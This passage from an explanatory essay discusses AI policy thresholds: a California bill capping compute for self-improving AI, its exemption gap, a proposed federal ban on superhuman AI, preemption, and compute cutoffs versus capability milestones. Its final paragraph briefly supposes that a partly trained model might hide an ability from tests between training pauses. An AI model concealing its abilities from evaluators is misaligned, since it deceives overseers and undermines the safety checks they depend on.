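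Lifland and colleagues support the bill and have advised one of its sponsors, but they see a serious gap in its exemption of models trained with 10^25 operations or less from both limits. If the number of operations needed to reach a given capability halves every eight months, a new model trained with 9 × 10^24 operations would match one that took about 2.5 × 10^25 a year earlier. A company could use the new, smaller model for its research while the larger one was still in its waiting period. They recommend removing or revising the exemption. They also object that each company could choose how to count its operations, and that independent checks would not start until October 2028, 18 months after the cap.

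Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) reports that the Office of Emergency Services would review and adjust both limits every quarter, and that Senator Josh Becker, who wrote the bill, expects it to cover five laboratories. From July 2027 the office could also slow AI progress in other ways or require that a minimum share of computing power go to safety. According to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*, the office would first have to make formal findings and consider less burdensome options. These conditions give companies some protection against arbitrary decisions, but the bill would still give an emergency agency more influence over the pace of AI research than California's legislators were willing to give the attorney general over a reporting rule.

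Other proposals describe in words what they would restrict. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) reports that the package announced on 7 December included a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI. The moratorium would need a definition that separates self-improvement from a programmer's everyday use of an AI assistant. MeriTalk reports that a federal bill Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in September would permanently ban AI systems that surpass human intelligence and would create a new agency to regulate advanced AI.

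Congress could also override the state bills. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reports that the draft Great American AI Act would block state laws on AI model development for three years. If it passed, California and its emergency office could not enforce a threshold of this kind, however often they updated it.

### Does a ban need a different kind of threshold?

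A reporting duty can use a crude threshold because applying it wrongly does little harm. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from a conservative American think tank, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. A mistaken ban can deprive people of a useful medicine or close an entire business, so a ban seems to need a threshold much closer to the real danger, which would favour a milestone.

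For a ban on training, however, a milestone usually comes too late. A developer has to know whether a training run is legal before starting it, and nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do. For this reason, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute settled for compute as an available proxy, although it would prefer to limit capabilities. Al Ramiah and colleagues add that tests for known dangers can miss unknown ones. Under the ban that Sanders proposed, a company that discovers only after training that its model surpasses human intelligence has already broken the law, and the dangerous system already exists. The new agency would probably have to translate the ban into a limit that can be measured before training.

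A ban on release is different because the model already exists, so evaluators can examine it first. The regulator can ask for evidence about the particular danger, and the company can fix the problem and try again. The choice of threshold therefore depends on when the prohibited act takes place. A ban on training needs a number that the developer can calculate beforehand, while a ban on release can use a milestone, perhaps with a number that determines which models need testing.

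Critics of compute bans can reply that a number can be easy to apply and still be unfair. According to the treaty draft, between 50 and 100 existing models were above 10^24 operations in mid-2025. People have used many of them without a catastrophe, which is direct evidence that the limit is over-inclusive. On this view, a government that cannot say which models are dangerous should not ban any of them, and should collect reports until it can. The objection is strong against a permanent ban on a wide range of ordinary models. It is weaker if the first dangerous model could do irreversible harm, because a government that waits for better evidence might not get it until the harm is done. How convincing the objection is therefore depends on how likely one thinks such a disaster is.

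Regulators could reduce the disagreement by using a compute cutoff to decide when to test a model and a milestone to decide whether training continues. A developer might train up to 10^25 operations, pause for tests, and continue to 3 × 10^25 only if the model had not reached a dangerous milestone. The treaty draft contains a version of this for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations, where the technical body could examine a partly trained model and halt the run if its abilities looked worrying. Pauses would delay harmless projects rather than ban them. But a partly trained model might hide an ability or gain it suddenly before the next pause, so the pauses would have to be close enough together to allow for what the tests could miss.
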